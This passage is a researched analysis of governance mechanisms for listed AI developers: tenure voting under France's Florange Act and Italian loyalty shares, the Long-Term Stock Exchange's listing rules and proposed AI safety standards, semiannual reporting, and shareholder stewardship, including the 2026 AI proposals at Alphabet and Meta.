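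Finally, a scheme can have a cap or an expiry date. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors how to vote, generally opposes directors at European companies with unequal voting rights. It makes exceptions for newly listed companies whose schemes end within seven years, and for schemes in which the gap between a holder's votes and its stake is no more than 10%.

### How the votes shift

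Suppose that insiders own a fraction s of the shares, long-held shares carry m votes each, and a fraction q of all shares qualifies, including all of the insiders'. The insiders' part of the vote is

m × s / (1 + (m − 1) × q)

If insiders own 30 of a company's 100 shares, and all 30 qualify for double votes along with 20 of the other 70, insiders have 60 of 150 votes, or 40%. That percentage depends heavily on how many of the other shares qualify.

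| Shares with double votes | Insiders' votes | All votes | Insiders' part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Insiders' 30 and 20 others | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| Insiders' 30 and 10 others, because half of the long-term outsiders do not register | 60 | 140 | 43% |
| Insiders' 30 only | 60 | 130 | 46% |
| All 100 | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| 20 outsiders' shares only | 30 | 120 | 25% |

Registration costs shift voting power towards insiders. Suppose a fund with $1 billion of the company's shares would lose 0.02% of their value a year to paperwork and forgone income from lending them out. Registering would cost the fund $200,000 a year for extra votes that are unlikely to change any result, so it doesn't register, and the insiders' share of the votes rises. The insiders pay the same rate but get control of the company in return.

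Insiders can control a company with less than half of all votes, because many shareholders do not vote. If insiders have 60 of 150 votes and outsiders cast only 60% of theirs, insiders cast 60 of 114 votes, or 53%. Under one share, one vote, the same turnout would give them 42% of the votes cast.

### France's Florange Act

The largest test of tenure voting came from a French law of March 2014, which gave registered shares in listed companies double votes after two years. The law dealt mostly with plant closures. It followed ArcelorMittal's decision in 2012 to close blast furnaces at Florange, in north-eastern France, and François Hollande's promise of reforms during his presidential campaign. Companies could already adopt the double-voting rule voluntarily, and more than half had. The rest had until 31 March 2016 to opt out, which required two-thirds of the votes cast.

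Changing the default shifted power to large minority shareholders. Before the law, an owner with 35% of the votes could not impose double votes on everyone else, but afterwards the same owner could stop the company from opting out of them.

Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste (2018), in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, followed 104 of the most heavily traded French companies. Of the 45 that had one vote per share, 31 opted out of double votes, with an average of 97.4% of the vote. Seven others voted on opting out but fell short of the two-thirds needed, although five of them won a simple majority. The remaining seven adopted double votes without voting on whether to opt out, and each had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes.

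The French state was the main obstacle to opting out. It spent €1.23 billion on extra Renault shares to help defeat the board's proposal to keep one vote per share, according to an earlier draft by Becht and colleagues. Among the 104 companies, the number with both tenure voting and the state as largest shareholder rose from three to eleven, so a law meant to reward patience gave the state more votes for the same money.

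Becht and colleagues found no sign that the law made other investors more patient. Holding periods, which they estimated from trading volumes, did not differ significantly between companies with and without double votes, before or after the law. They also found no significant effect on companies' market values. The companies that switched were worth less relative to their assets, but this was already true before the law. Among companies going public, the proportion with tenure voting rose from 50% to 61%, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 122.

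### Why other studies of the Act disagree

*The Effect of Tenure-Based Voting Rights on Stock Market Attractiveness* (Bourveau, Brochet and Garel, 2018) studied 258 French companies before and after a law that gave long-held shares double votes unless a company rejected them. Of the 86 companies without double votes before the law, 59 rejected them. Foreign institutions' ownership fell by 2.2 percentage points more in companies that received double votes by default than in all the others, a difference of about a tenth of its average level. The fall was concentrated in companies where one investor owned at least 20%, which suggests that foreign institutions feared a stronger dominant owner.

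The published version, *The Capital Market Consequences of Tenure-Based Voting Rights* (2022), reports that long-term foreign institutions reduced their ownership while insiders and families increased theirs. Companies that adopted double votes by default also had significantly lower stock returns than companies that rejected them, and their environmental and social performance deteriorated. This last result is discouraging, and it is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring harm to outsiders.

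*Encouraging long-term shareholders* (Belot, Ginglinger and Starks, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion from share prices, which fell at companies that opted out of double votes and rose at those that newly adopted them. Of the more than 400 companies in the sample, 153 had started with one vote per share, and 105 of those kept it. An earlier version of the paper suggests that double votes encourage long-term shareholders to do the costly work of monitoring managers, which benefits all shareholders.

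In all three samples, about 69% of affected companies kept one vote per share. The studies differ on how investors reacted, partly because they measured prices at different times. Belot and colleagues found that prices fell when companies registered the proposal to opt out. Bourveau and colleagues found that prices rose around the later shareholder meeting if the proposal passed. Neither date is a clean test. Becht and colleagues object that most results were predictable, that agendas contained other important business, and that companies that switched without a vote had no single date to study. They found no significant effect in their own test around the meetings, and they do not consider it conclusive.

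The longer-term results avoid the problem of dates, but tenure voting may not explain them. Companies became default adopters largely because a government or family blocked the alternative, so their later returns may reflect that owner's decisions or how their industries performed. The fall in foreign ownership is more convincing because it is measured against each company's own past. France provides good evidence that tenure voting strengthens large owners but little that it attracts patient ones. The French evidence also does not show whether the change made companies more or less valuable.

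### Italy and the United States

Since 2014, Italy has let companies give double votes to shares held for two years. Bajo, Barbi and colleagues (2019), in *Bolstering Family Control*, counted 45 adopters by the end of 2018, about a fifth of companies on the main market. Family companies were two to four times as likely to adopt as others, although controlling families already owned more than half of the shares on average. Institutional investors generally voted against the change but did not sell, and share prices did not fall. The paper also gives a later count of 71 adopters, almost a third of Italian listed companies.

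There is some evidence that controlling shareholders sold part of their holdings after adoption. In the 100-share example, insiders could sell almost nine of their 30 shares and still have 30% of the votes, if the buyers did not yet qualify for extra votes. This weakens the case for tenure voting as a way to lengthen horizons, because an owner who keeps control with a smaller stake bears less of the company's later losses.

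Passador (2025), in *How Tenure-Based Voting Regimes Affect Minority Shareholders*, examined 412 Italian listed companies from 2013 to 2022. Those with loyalty shares had steadier ownership, held more cash and paid about 14% less in dividends. An AI developer could spend retained cash on safety tests or on a larger data centre, and the voting rule does not favour the tests. Steady ownership may have led companies to adopt loyalty shares rather than resulted from them, since families that never intended to sell were the keenest adopters.

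Few American companies have tried tenure voting. Bourveau and colleagues cite Lynne Dallas and Jordan Barry's study of twelve companies that introduced it between 1985 and 1987. Shares usually carried three, five or ten votes each after being held for three or four years. Tenure voting gave existing long-term shareholders more power but did not seem to encourage shareholders to hold for longer.

The food company J.M. Smucker, for example, gives shares ten votes each on certain matters once an investor has held them for more than four years. Becht analyzed the company's 2020 vote on a pay plan. Two members of the Smucker family owned about 4% of the shares and could have cast up to 22.6% of the votes. If they did, the remaining votes were too few for Vanguard and BlackRock to have cast ten for every share they held, even though both had been large shareholders for years. So American index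 funds seem to have much the same difficulty as European ones.

### Rewarding patience with votes or money

Bolton and Samama (2014) argue in *Loyalty-Shares* that companies should reward investors who stay long enough to oversee managers, since other shareholders benefit from that oversight without contributing to it. Extra votes are one possible reward, and they would make a patient investor's objections harder to ignore. But Bolton and Samama prefer a warrant to buy more shares later at today's price, partly because extra votes could entrench the chief executive.

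In one example, a share costs $100 and investors receive a warrant worth $2 for each share they hold for three years. If only 10% of the shares qualify, the warrants cost all shareholders an average of 20 cents a share. Short-term investors lose that 20 cents and long-term investors gain a net $1.80 a share, without any change in control.

Warrants have a drawback at an AI developer because they reward investors for gambling, just as options reward executives for it. Extra votes do not create this financial incentive.

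The entrenchment objection is still serious, because the investors most likely to use extra votes are those who already have power. Vos, reporting on a roundtable of experts, describes an apparent consensus that loyalty votes strengthen controlling shareholders but do not make institutional or retail investors hold for longer. Becht goes further and calls them dual-class shares in disguise. Companies can benefit from the disguise, because some index providers exclude companies with dual-class shares but admit those with loyalty votes, on the theory that any investor can earn the extra votes.

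Founders may have less need in future to use tenure voting as a disguise for keeping control. *Multiple Voting Rights Are Arriving in France* (Oudin and Gossner, 2024) describes a 2024 French law that allows shares with multiple votes, ahead of a European directive requiring all member states to allow them. Tenure voting is still better for outsiders in one respect than a permanent class of founders' shares that anyone can inherit or buy, because the extra votes disappear when the holder sells to a stranger.

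### What tenure voting could add at an AI developer

Tenure voting would change very little at SpaceX. If votes doubled on every share Musk does not own and stayed the same on his, his voting power would fall from 82.4% to about 70%. Other shareholders would need almost five times their present votes to outvote him, and even then his Class B shares would elect a majority of the board. Alphabet's and Meta's founders also rely on shares with extra votes and have no obvious reason to dilute them.

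At Anthropic, the founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so tenure voting could redistribute only the other 49.9%, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the board. A scheme that counted holding time from the listing would not give anyone extra votes before November 2028.

A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove some of OpenAI's directors. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 15%, the support needed from the other shares to remove them over its opposition would drop from about 90% to 78%. Giving only the foundation two votes per share would bring the figure back to about 90%. Tenure voting could therefore let the foundation sell shares to pay for grants while keeping some of its protection against being outvoted.

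Much of that gain would disappear if other early investors also qualified. If 50 of the other 85 shares carried double votes, about 81% of the other shareholders' votes would be enough for a removal. The company would have to decide whether years of ownership before the listing count. Becht and colleagues found that French companies going public before the Florange Act almost always let existing shareholders keep their double votes, while new investors started with one vote per share. If OpenAI did the same, Microsoft and the venture funds would benefit along with the foundation.

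How long someone has held a share is weak evidence of whether they care about safety. A hedge fund that joined a private funding round in 2024 could have two votes per share, while a charity that bought shares after an accident, in order to press for better testing, would have one. The exception for relatives also has an odd result, since a founder could pass on the extra votes by leaving shares to their children but not by giving the shares to a charity, unless the company wrote a further exception.

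Pension funds and other universal owners have more reason to care, but they are among the investors least able to register. A fairer scheme would deny extra votes to insiders and track everyone else's holding period automatically, as the planners of America's Long-Term Stock Exchange once envisaged. In the 100-share example, that would cut the insiders' portion of the votes from 30% to 25%. Index funds would probably gain the most votes, but their managers would still have little financial reason to spend money deciding how to use them. Pension funds that set their own voting policies might use their votes better. However, insiders with enough votes to block the scheme would have to agree to it first.

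## Listing on the Long-Term Stock Exchange

A stock exchange can refuse to list a company that breaks its rules, so it could in principle hold a developer to a promise to be patient. The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) is the only American exchange whose listing rules set out long-term principles. It requires companies to publish policies on how they plan for the long term but lets them decide most of the content.

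### From tenure voting to published policies

Eric Ries, the entrepreneur who created the Lean Startup method of building companies, had the idea for the exchange but did not at first expect to run it. According to Contrary Research's *Long-Term Stock Exchange*, he started it when nobody else would. He founded its parent company in 2012 and announced the exchange in 2016.

The early plans included tenure voting. The SEC resisted Ries's first proposals and approved the exchange only after revisions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Long-Term Stock Exchange*. The SEC gave its approval in May 2019, and trading began in September 2020. The long-term listing rule, which the SEC approved in August 2019, gives no shareholder extra votes. The exchange said at the time that it would propose further changes to encourage companies and investors to think longer term, according to the SEC's *Notice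 of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019).

### What a listed company must do

Companies must adopt five policies. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) lists the minimum contents of each. The last column of this table gives examples of what the rule still seems to allow.

| Policy | What the company must explain | What it can still do |
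| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholders | Which groups are critical to its long-term success, its effect on the environment and its community, and its approach to diversity, to investing in employees and to rewarding those who contribute | Leave people whom its products might harm off the list of critical groups |
| Strategy | How long its horizon is, and how its plans and measures of success fit that horizon | Choose a horizon of three years |
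| Pay | How executives' and directors' pay fits its long-term success | Set no minimum vesting or holding period |
| Board | How directors take part in long-term planning, and who oversees it | Leave the work to the full board, with no specialist committee |
| Investors | How it deals with long-term investors | Give them no extra votes or rights |

The policies must be consistent with five principles, one of which is that companies should measure success in "years and decades". Beyond that, the company need only review its policies every year, publish them free on its website, and tell shareholders where to find them. The exchange has acknowledged that much of the pay policy repeats what American companies already disclose.

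If a company does not comply, it must announce this publicly within four business days of receiving the exchange's notice. It then has 45 days to submit a plan, and the exchange can allow it up to 180 days to comply, reprimand it publicly or start delisting it. But the company can also comply by rewriting the policy, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change to Amend LTSE Rule 14.501* (2021).

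Suppose a developer's pay policy requires executives to hold their shares for ten years, but the board lets the chief executive sell in year three. The exchange could object, and the board could respond by changing the policy to three years. The exchange would then have to argue that three years is inconsistent with its principles, which would be hard because the principles don't specify a number of years. Under the rule, a board could still be embarrassed by breaking a public promise, and some boards would care a lot about that.

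### Why the shares trade elsewhere

Companies listed on LTSE have so far used dual listing, which means they keep their main listing on another exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and add LTSE as a second. The shares are identical wherever they trade. An investor can buy a share through the NYSE and sell it through LTSE a minute later, so LTSE cannot reserve a company's shares for patient owners.

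American exchanges can also host trading in shares listed only on their competitors, and brokers send orders wherever they expect the best result. On LTSE's first day, investors traded 283,765 shares worth $117.7 million there, almost a year before any company listed on it. Trading in American shares is now spread across 17 exchanges, 31 alternative trading systems and many brokers that fill orders themselves. LTSE handles less than 1% of it, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (May 2026). This percentage indicates how much business LTSE wins from brokers, not whether its listed companies plan for the long term.

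### Who has joined and left

The software companies Asana and Twilio were the first to list, in August 2021. *Twilio, Asana to List on Long-Term Stock* (2021) reported that both chief executives were early investors in the exchange, with stakes below 1.5%. Their decision to list was therefore a weak test of outside demand. Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021) described the exchange's plan to start with dual listings of companies that were already public, then add dual listings for companies going public, and finally compete for main listings.

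Twilio, by far the larger of the two, left after 16 months. Twilio (2022) said that it had reviewed its discretionary spending and that the costs of a dual listing were "no longer justified". The review was part of a commitment to reach an operating profit, by the company's own adjusted measure, from 2023. Twilio did not say how large the listing costs were. Leaving took little more than a formal notice, in which Twilio said its NYSE listing would be unaffected.

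The clothing resale company ThredUp joined LTSE in 2023, and the Latin American trade bank Bladex has also joined. On 1 December 2026, LTSE's website featured Asana, Bladex and ThredUp, which all have their main listing elsewhere. More than five years after its first listings, the exchange seems to have only a handful of companies.

No published study appears to compare these companies' investment, executive pay or shareholder turnover before and after they joined. A study of three or four companies could establish little anyway, especially because technology share prices fell sharply in 2022, soon after the first two listed. Selection would also be a problem, because LTSE presents itself as an exchange for the top 10% to 15% of public companies committed to long-term value, and such companies might have planned ahead without joining. When Twilio joined, its chief executive said that creating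 long-term value had been part of the company since its first day, according to a joint announcement published by Asana.

LTSE's sales material, *Realize Your Company's Long-Term Vision*, cites a 2019 paper that links a strong focus on stakeholders with a 3.5% rise in company value. No company listed on the exchange until 2021, so the paper cannot be evidence that listing there has this effect.

### Free services and trading discounts

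LTSE offers listed companies free help with their investors. PolicyRisk's *LTSE Extends Free Perks for Listed Firms to Four Years* reports that the exchange raised the maximum term of these services from three years to four in 2025. It raised the maximum to five years in April 2026. PolicyRisk's *LTSE Expands Free Services for Listed Companies* (2026) puts the retail value of the market research package at about $150,000 a year, or $750,000 over five years. The exchange's affiliate can also pay an outside firm to find suitable investors and introduce them to the company. This may be the most useful service for a company that wants patient shareholders, because the exchange has no control over who buys the shares.

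The exchange justified the fifth year of free services by saying that companies need several annual reporting cycles to build a stable group of shareholders, and that it has to compete for listings. It acknowledged in an SEC notice of April 2026 that rival exchanges had usually offered free services for up to four years.

Other incentives are for brokers and trading firms. New members pay no membership fee for six months and half the usual rate for the next six, which saves them $7,500 of the $10,000 annual fee. They get similar discounts on data and connections. Members that quote competitive prices in enough different shares receive a rebate of 0.4 cents for each share they trade. In February 2026 the exchange cut the number of different shares they must quote from 2,000 to 1,000, according to an SEC notice from that month. In June it proposed new rules for market makers, firms that stand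 ready to buy and sell, including a programme for shares that have their main listing elsewhere. The SEC's *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* (2026) extended the deadline to 16 September for deciding on these rules or opening proceedings on whether to reject them.

This suggests that LTSE has to work hard to attract both listings and trades. Its short list of listed companies after five years is better evidence of weak demand than its fee discounts, because new exchanges commonly discount their fees and the NYSE has a similar scheme for new members.

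### Replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones

LTSE may have its widest influence through a rule change that would also apply to companies that never list there. In September 2025, it petitioned the SEC to give public companies the option of publishing results every six months instead of every three. In CFO Brew's *The stock exchange that asked the SEC for quarterly reporting changes* (2026), the exchange's representative, Harts, argues that this would free managers to concentrate on long-term plans. The SEC proposed such an option in May 2026, according to *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026), but it will take effect only if the commission adopts a final rule.

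LTSE points out that the United States relied on half-yearly reports for more than a decade while its economy grew strongly. That is weak evidence, since growth in those years had many other causes. Britain offers a better test because it began requiring quarterly updates from listed companies in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (2017), by Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal, found no significant effect on investment when the requirement began. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped the updates by the end of 2015, and those that stopped did not invest significantly more than those that continued.

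British companies could meet the requirement with a short written statement, though, whereas American companies must publish quarterly accounts. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that American companies' investment fell sharply when they began to report more often between 1950 and 1970. Frequent accounts may therefore discourage investment even if brief updates do not. The British experience still suggests that few companies would use the option, because investors and analysts are used to quarterly figures.

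If an AI developer reported every six months instead of every quarter, it would have two fewer occasions a year to cut safety research to meet an earnings target, but its executives' shares would vest on the same schedule. The Anthropic founders' 2026 awards vest quarterly. With half-yearly reports, some of those shares would vest when the latest accounts were many months old, and insiders would have a larger information advantage over buyers. Outsiders might also wait longer to learn of a safety problem, because quarterly reports must include important changes in a company's risks. A board worried about short-termism could instead lengthen the holding period, which would not reduce disclosure.

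### What LTSE could have added at Anthropic

Anthropic chose Nasdaq for its November 2026 listing, but it could also have listed on LTSE, and presumably still could. The cost that put off Twilio would hardly matter to a company that had just raised $93.5 billion.

The five policies would have added little to Anthropic's existing commitments. A stakeholder policy that the board can rewrite is weaker than the directors' legal duty to consider outsiders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect most of the board. Listing on LTSE would not have lengthened the lock-up, changed anyone's voting power or kept short-term traders away.

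The strategy and pay policies might have been more useful, because Anthropic would have had to state its horizon and explain how pay fits it. If it had published a horizon of twenty years, investors could have cited that number at shareholder meetings and asked why its founders' awards vest over several years, with no reported safety condition.

On 1 December 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's first day of trading, LTSE announced proposed AI safety standards that address harm to outsiders more directly. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting. If the SEC approves them, an independent examiner would at least check whether the safeguards exist, which the five policies do not require.

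The value of an outside examination depends on whether the examiner can see confidential test results and whether a bad report has consequences. Anthropic and five other companies have already promised the White House that they will hire external auditors. An exchange's standards could make such audits a condition of listing, but only for companies that chose to list and stay listed.

Some critics think no exchange's standards could be enough. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) argues that a company that warns of catastrophe should not sell shares to the public until a public authority can assess the danger and stop the technology's deployment. An exchange can stop a company's shares from trading on its own market, but it cannot make the company withdraw a model.

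### Rules that a company could not walk away from

A listing rule binds a company only if leaving the exchange costs more than complying. Suppose a safety standard would delay a model and cost its developer $3 billion. If the developer is also listed on Nasdaq, it could avoid that cost by leaving the Long-Term Stock Exchange. It would lose little more than the market research it had received for free, worth $150,000 a year, and its shares would continue to trade on Nasdaq.

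An exchange could make leaving expensive by requiring a deposit. The developer might place $5 billion of government bonds in an outside trust for ten years, and forfeit them if it broke the rules or left early. It would keep the interest, but if the bonds paid 4% and the developer could have earned 15% elsewhere, the deposit would cost it $550 million a year, so few companies would volunteer. A cheaper method is to write the commitments into the company's charter, so that they survive a delisting, and require the consent of shareholders other than the founders and executives to change them.

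The commitments would also have to be specific. For example, an exchange could set a minimum holding period for executives' shares and apply any later change only to new awards, so that a board could not cure a breach by rewriting its policy. Outside examiners should decide whether a company has broken the rules, because an exchange with only a handful of listed companies would be very reluctant to expel one. The exchange could pay the examiners from a common fund, so that no developer hires its own.

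Even then, careless developers would probably list elsewhere. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2021), LTSE said its rules would not harm competition because companies that disliked its standards could use another exchange. The SEC's clawback rule prevented this by binding every American exchange. A similar rule on AI safety would probably need new legislation, since Congress had told the SEC to write the clawback rule. An AI safety rule would cover SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic immediately, but OpenAI only after it lists. It would also give developers that disliked the terms a reason to stay private.

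## Engaging and voting as a shareholder on AI governance

Shareholders can press a developer on safety without waiting for an exchange or a legislature to write a rule. They can do this through stewardship, which means using votes, meetings and public pressure to influence a company whose shares they own. Stewardship costs much less than a new ownership structure and can start immediately, but in most cases the directors can refuse.

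### From a letter to a sale

Suppose a pension fund owns $500 million of a listed AI developer's shares and worries that the company cuts safety tests short to meet launch dates. The fund would normally start by publishing what it expects of every AI company it owns, such as a board committee that reviews test results before each major release. It would then ask for a meeting. Specific requests work better there, because a company can agree to "take safety seriously" without changing anything, but the fund can check whether it has published how long it tested each model.

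If meetings achieve nothing, the fund can escalate by writing to the chair, working with other investors or criticising the company in public. It can also file a resolution, or support someone else's, for all shareholders to vote on at the annual meeting. In the United States, these are usually called shareholder proposals, and most are only requests, so the board may legally ignore even one that passes.

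A vote against a director can have more force. At most large American companies, a director who gets less than half of the votes cast must offer to resign, though the board can reject the offer, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). Such defeats are rare, occurring in 18 of the 8,167 director elections that Boardroom Alpha had tracked by 21 May 2026.

The fund's last resort is to sell its shares. Selling ends its influence but leaves its other investments exposed to an AI accident, and the buyer may care less about safety.

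### What stewardship codes require

A stewardship code describes how investors should oversee the companies they own. Britain introduced the first in 2010, and its accounting and governance regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has now revised it. The *UK Stewardship Code 2026* is voluntary. Investors who sign it must apply its principles and explain how they did so, and the FRC judges the quality of that explanation before it lists an investor publicly, according to Linklaters' *UK FRC's streamlined Stewardship Code 2026 redefines long-term sustainable value*.

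Signatories to the UK Stewardship Code now describe their policies every four years and report on their activities and results every year. FRC (2025) also wrote separate principles for asset owners, asset managers and their advisers, including investment consultants and proxy advisers, who recommend how to vote. The last list under the 2020 code had 291 signatories with £57.3 trillion under management, according to LexisNexis' *FRC announces final UK Stewardship Code 2020 signatories ahead of 2026 transition*.

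The code does not require anyone to vote a particular way. A manager could presumably oppose every proposal on AI safety and stay on the list if it explained its reasons well. The revision also narrowed the code's definition of stewardship. The 2020 version defined it as creating long-term value for clients in a way that led to lasting benefits for the economy, the environment and society. The new definition keeps long-term value for clients but drops the direct reference to those wider benefits, according to a briefing from the investor network PRI. The code therefore still encourages investors to think long term, but it gives them less reason to consider harm to people outside the company.

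There is little evidence that stewardship codes change investors' behaviour. In a 2018 review for the government, John Kingman concluded that the British code was not effective in practice, and suggested abolishing it if it continued to produce only boilerplate. The FRC responded in its 2020 version by asking signatories to report results as well as policies. It later commissioned researchers to interview signatories, most of whom reported larger stewardship teams and better engagement. But signatories have an interest in saying so, and investors who already took stewardship seriously were the most likely to sign. The FRC's main sanction is removing investors from the list of signatories, and it will not remove any existing signatory during 2026 while investors get used to the new rules.

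### How often engagement succeeds

The best-known study of private engagement is *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li. They studied one large asset manager's records of 2,152 engagements on environmental, social and governance matters with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded, after an average of roughly a year and a half. Over the year after the manager first made contact, share prices rose about 7% more than expected where the engagement succeeded, and moved about as expected where it failed. Engagements were more likely to succeed at companies with a reputation to protect and, on environmental and social matters, when investors worked together.

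Leading AI developers have reputations to protect. But a success rate of one in five would be too low to rely on to prevent a catastrophe, and a developer may release several generations of models in a year and a half. The manager also chose its targets and decided what counted as success, so some of these companies might have made the change anyway.

Votes on proposals allow a cleaner test, because researchers can compare proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe did this for governance proposals, much as Flammer and Bansal did for executive pay. According to a summary in *Lobby Day* by the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026), passing a proposal raised the share price by 1.3% more than expected, and each measure a company later adopted added about 2.8% to its value. These proposals mostly strengthened shareholders' rights,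 so the result does not show that a safety proposal would raise the share price or benefit outsiders.

José Azar, Miguel Duro and two colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring harm to outsiders by studying carbon emissions at companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street invested. The three index managers focused their engagement on large companies with high emissions in which they held big stakes. When they owned more of a company, its emissions tended to fall afterwards, and this link grew stronger as the managers made public commitments on emissions. The result is encouraging because index managers have a weak incentive to oversee companies, but it is a correlation, and other pressures on large polluters were growing at the same time.

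The emissions result is hard to apply to AI. A fund manager can compare two companies' emissions in tonnes each year, but nobody has an equally good measure of how likely a developer is to cause a disaster. Most of the polluters also had no founder who could outvote all the other shareholders. The index managers have since left or reduced their part in joint climate campaigns, partly because of political pressure in the United States. Pressing companies on AI could become just as contentious there.

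### What large owners ask of AI companies

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which makes it close to being a universal owner. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, published its expectations for responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be open about how they design, test and use it, and managers to address risks to society as well as to the business. The fund also supports regulation of AI. This makes sense because it owns shares in every large listed developer, so it gains little if one slows down and another takes its customers.

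In 2024, the fund and the British manager Legal & General backed an American union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote. Apple has one vote per share, so no founder with extra votes lowered the result.

Smaller investors have made more detailed requests. A Canadian church's pension plan asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the charter of its board's audit committee. The committee would have reviewed how Alphabet applied its AI policies and taken significant matters to the full board. The proposal, published by PRI as *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, criticizes Alphabet for removing civil and human rights from two committees' formal duties in October 2025. It lists Microsoft and Cisco among the companies that have already given a board committee responsibility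 for AI. Alphabet's board replied that it had enough technical knowledge and had just created a Risk and Compliance Committee.

Even the largest shareholders find it hard to threaten to sell. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules that had led the country's sovereign wealth fund to drop companies. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its stakes in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which make up a large part of the world stock market. The concern was the companies' work for Israel rather than AI safety, but a fund that cannot readily sell has lost some of its bargaining power on either subject.

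### The 2026 votes at Alphabet and Meta

All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026 failed. Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold nearly 53% of the votes, so no proposal that both opposed could have passed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) takes its totals from the company's filing and estimates how outside shareholders voted.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes, and every shareholder proposal failed on 27 May. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) does not separate his votes from other people's, but it gives enough information for an estimate. A proposal for a report on how Meta oversees the data it uses for AI received 503,719,383 votes for and 4,446,931,952 against, or 10.2% support. Holders of 342,307,492 Class B shares, with ten votes each, took part in the meeting. If all of them voted against:

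outside votes against = 4,446,931,952 − 10 × 342,307,492 = 1,023,857,032

outside support = 503,719,383 / (503,719,383 + 1,023,857,032) ≈ 33%

At most about a third of the outside votes therefore supported the report, because outside support was lower if any Class B holder voted for the proposal or abstained. *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter corpgov, removed only Zuckerberg's own shares and got almost the same figure, 32.9%. The same method gives the other Meta estimates in this table.

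| Proposal | Support, all votes | Estimated support, outside shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 96% |
| Alphabet: report on data used for AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet: report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85% |
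| Meta: report on data used for AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta: privacy assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Meta: report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% |

(The Alphabet percentages count abstentions and the Meta ones do not, which makes little difference.)

Founder control defeated the proposals for equal votes, which outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted. The AI proposals would all have failed even if the founders' shares had not been counted. Outside shareholders rejected the proposal to link pay to child safety by about eight to one. They may have thought it was badly designed or doubted that shareholders should write pay plans, but a board that wants to resist safety-linked pay can reasonably say that its investors have not asked for it.

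Average support for AI proposals across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also fell, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The number of proposals rose over the same period, so later ones may have been weaker or narrower. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The highest support in 2026 was 18.4%, for a report on whether data centres would prevent Amazon from meeting its climate targets.

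None of the AI proposals at Alphabet or Meta covered model theft, biological weapons or testing before release. Investors at these companies have not yet voted on a well-drafted proposal on catastrophic risk, so the past votes are weak evidence of how they would treat one.

Founders' votes also make it harder to resubmit a proposal. Under the current US rule, a company may exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on much the same subject in the past five years and support was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. At Meta's 2026 turnout, a proposal would have needed about 49% of the outside votes to reach 15% overall, and 81% to reach 25%. The AI data proposal has had two votes at each company and stayed below 15% in both, so either company could probably exclude it in 2027.

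### How American rules on proposals are changing

SEC Rule 14a-8 requires listed companies to include proposals from qualifying shareholders on the ballot they send to every investor. The rule slightly favors patient shareholders, who need only $2,000 of shares to file a proposal if they have held them for three years, compared with $25,000 if they have held them for one. A company may exclude a proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. For decades, companies usually asked first whether the SEC's staff would object to an exclusion.

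In November 2025, the SEC staff stopped answering nearly all of these requests for the coming season, citing a backlog after the government shutdown and the guidance they had already published. A company could still get a letter of no objection by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff would rely on that declaration alone. In August 2026, they ended the replies altogether, as the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) explains. Companies must still give notice when they exclude a proposal, but a shareholder who disagrees now has to sue or accept the exclusion.

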